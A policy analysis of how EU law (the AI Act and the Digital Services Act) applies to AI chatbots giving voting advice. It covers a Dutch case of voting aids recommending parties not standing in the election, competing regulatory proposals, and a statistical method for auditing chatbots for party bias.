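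National authorities also need the power to act. In February 2026, Dutch media reported that AI voting aids for the municipal elections were recommending parties that weren't standing. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its maker later took it offline. Such a website exists to recommend parties, so it fits the high-risk category much more clearly than a general chatbot. But in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026), the interior minister wrote that no Dutch body had the authority to act against unreliable AI voting aids. The government was still preparing the law needed to enforce the AI Act, and in the meantime the minister was talking to chatbot providers and warning voters. He also wrote that such tools remain unreliable even when their makers give the model very strict instructions.

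The AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to democratic processes, whether or not a chatbot counts as a voting aid. According to the minister's answers, the European AI Office is the supervisor. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed all of the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, and xAI has signed parts of it, Firstpost reports. The Act's duties for these providers concern a model's general risks, so they don't set a standard for matching voters with parties.

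### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. In April 2024, the European Commission issued guidelines on how these services should protect elections. Weinmann and Allen report that, for AI-generated answers, the Commission recommends using reliable sources such as official election sites, encouraging users to check them, and warning that an AI system wrote the text.

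The guidelines therefore don't require a chatbot to refuse. A chatbot that refuses without linking to an official source leaves out much of what the Commission recommends.

The DSA covers AI answers inside Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which the Commission has designated as very large search engines. Stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are harder to classify because they can search the web, but they write a new answer from what they find and adapt it to the user. In April 2026, Liberties described their status as open to interpretation. It argues that the law should classify chatbots by how people use them, and that both should count as very large search engines because people use them to find information.

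### Proposals for new rules

Liberties repeated that demand in its full July 2026 report, which MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) summarises. Simon, writing for Liberties, adds that chatbots shouldn't give personalised voting advice unless they meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability. She wants regulators to close the gap between the DSA and the AI Act and to treat chatbots that can influence voters as "democratic-impact systems".

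Erikson wants chatbots to keep giving voting advice while regulators improve it. Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned such advice altogether in March 2026, which she considers too sweeping. The EU requires political advertisements to show how they were targeted at users, and she would extend such disclosure to chatbots in other countries. She acknowledges that the EU's rules led major platforms to stop carrying political advertising there.

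She also proposes that companies adopt policies on voting advice and let independent auditors check the policies and the advice. A politically independent agency could oversee the audits, or universities and civil society groups could carry them out with public or company funding. Few voters would read the results, but newspapers could report them, as they did with the Dutch test.

Simon and Erikson mainly disagree about whether a chatbot should give personalised advice before it has passed such a check. Erikson would allow this, and Simon would not. Both proposals need a measurable standard, but neither sets one.

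Auditors could use the Dutch method to test chatbots for party bias. They would create voter profiles by slightly varying each party's official answers, and limit how far a party's share of recommendations may exceed its share of the profiles. With 1,000 profiles spread evenly across 15 parties, an unbiased adviser's share for one party would typically vary by chance by no more than about 0.8 points, so an excess of 3 points would be easy to detect. The auditors would also have to record refusals separately for each party's profiles and classify each answer by the party it favours, regardless of its opening sentence. Because companies often update their models without notice, auditors would have to repeat the test shortly before each election.
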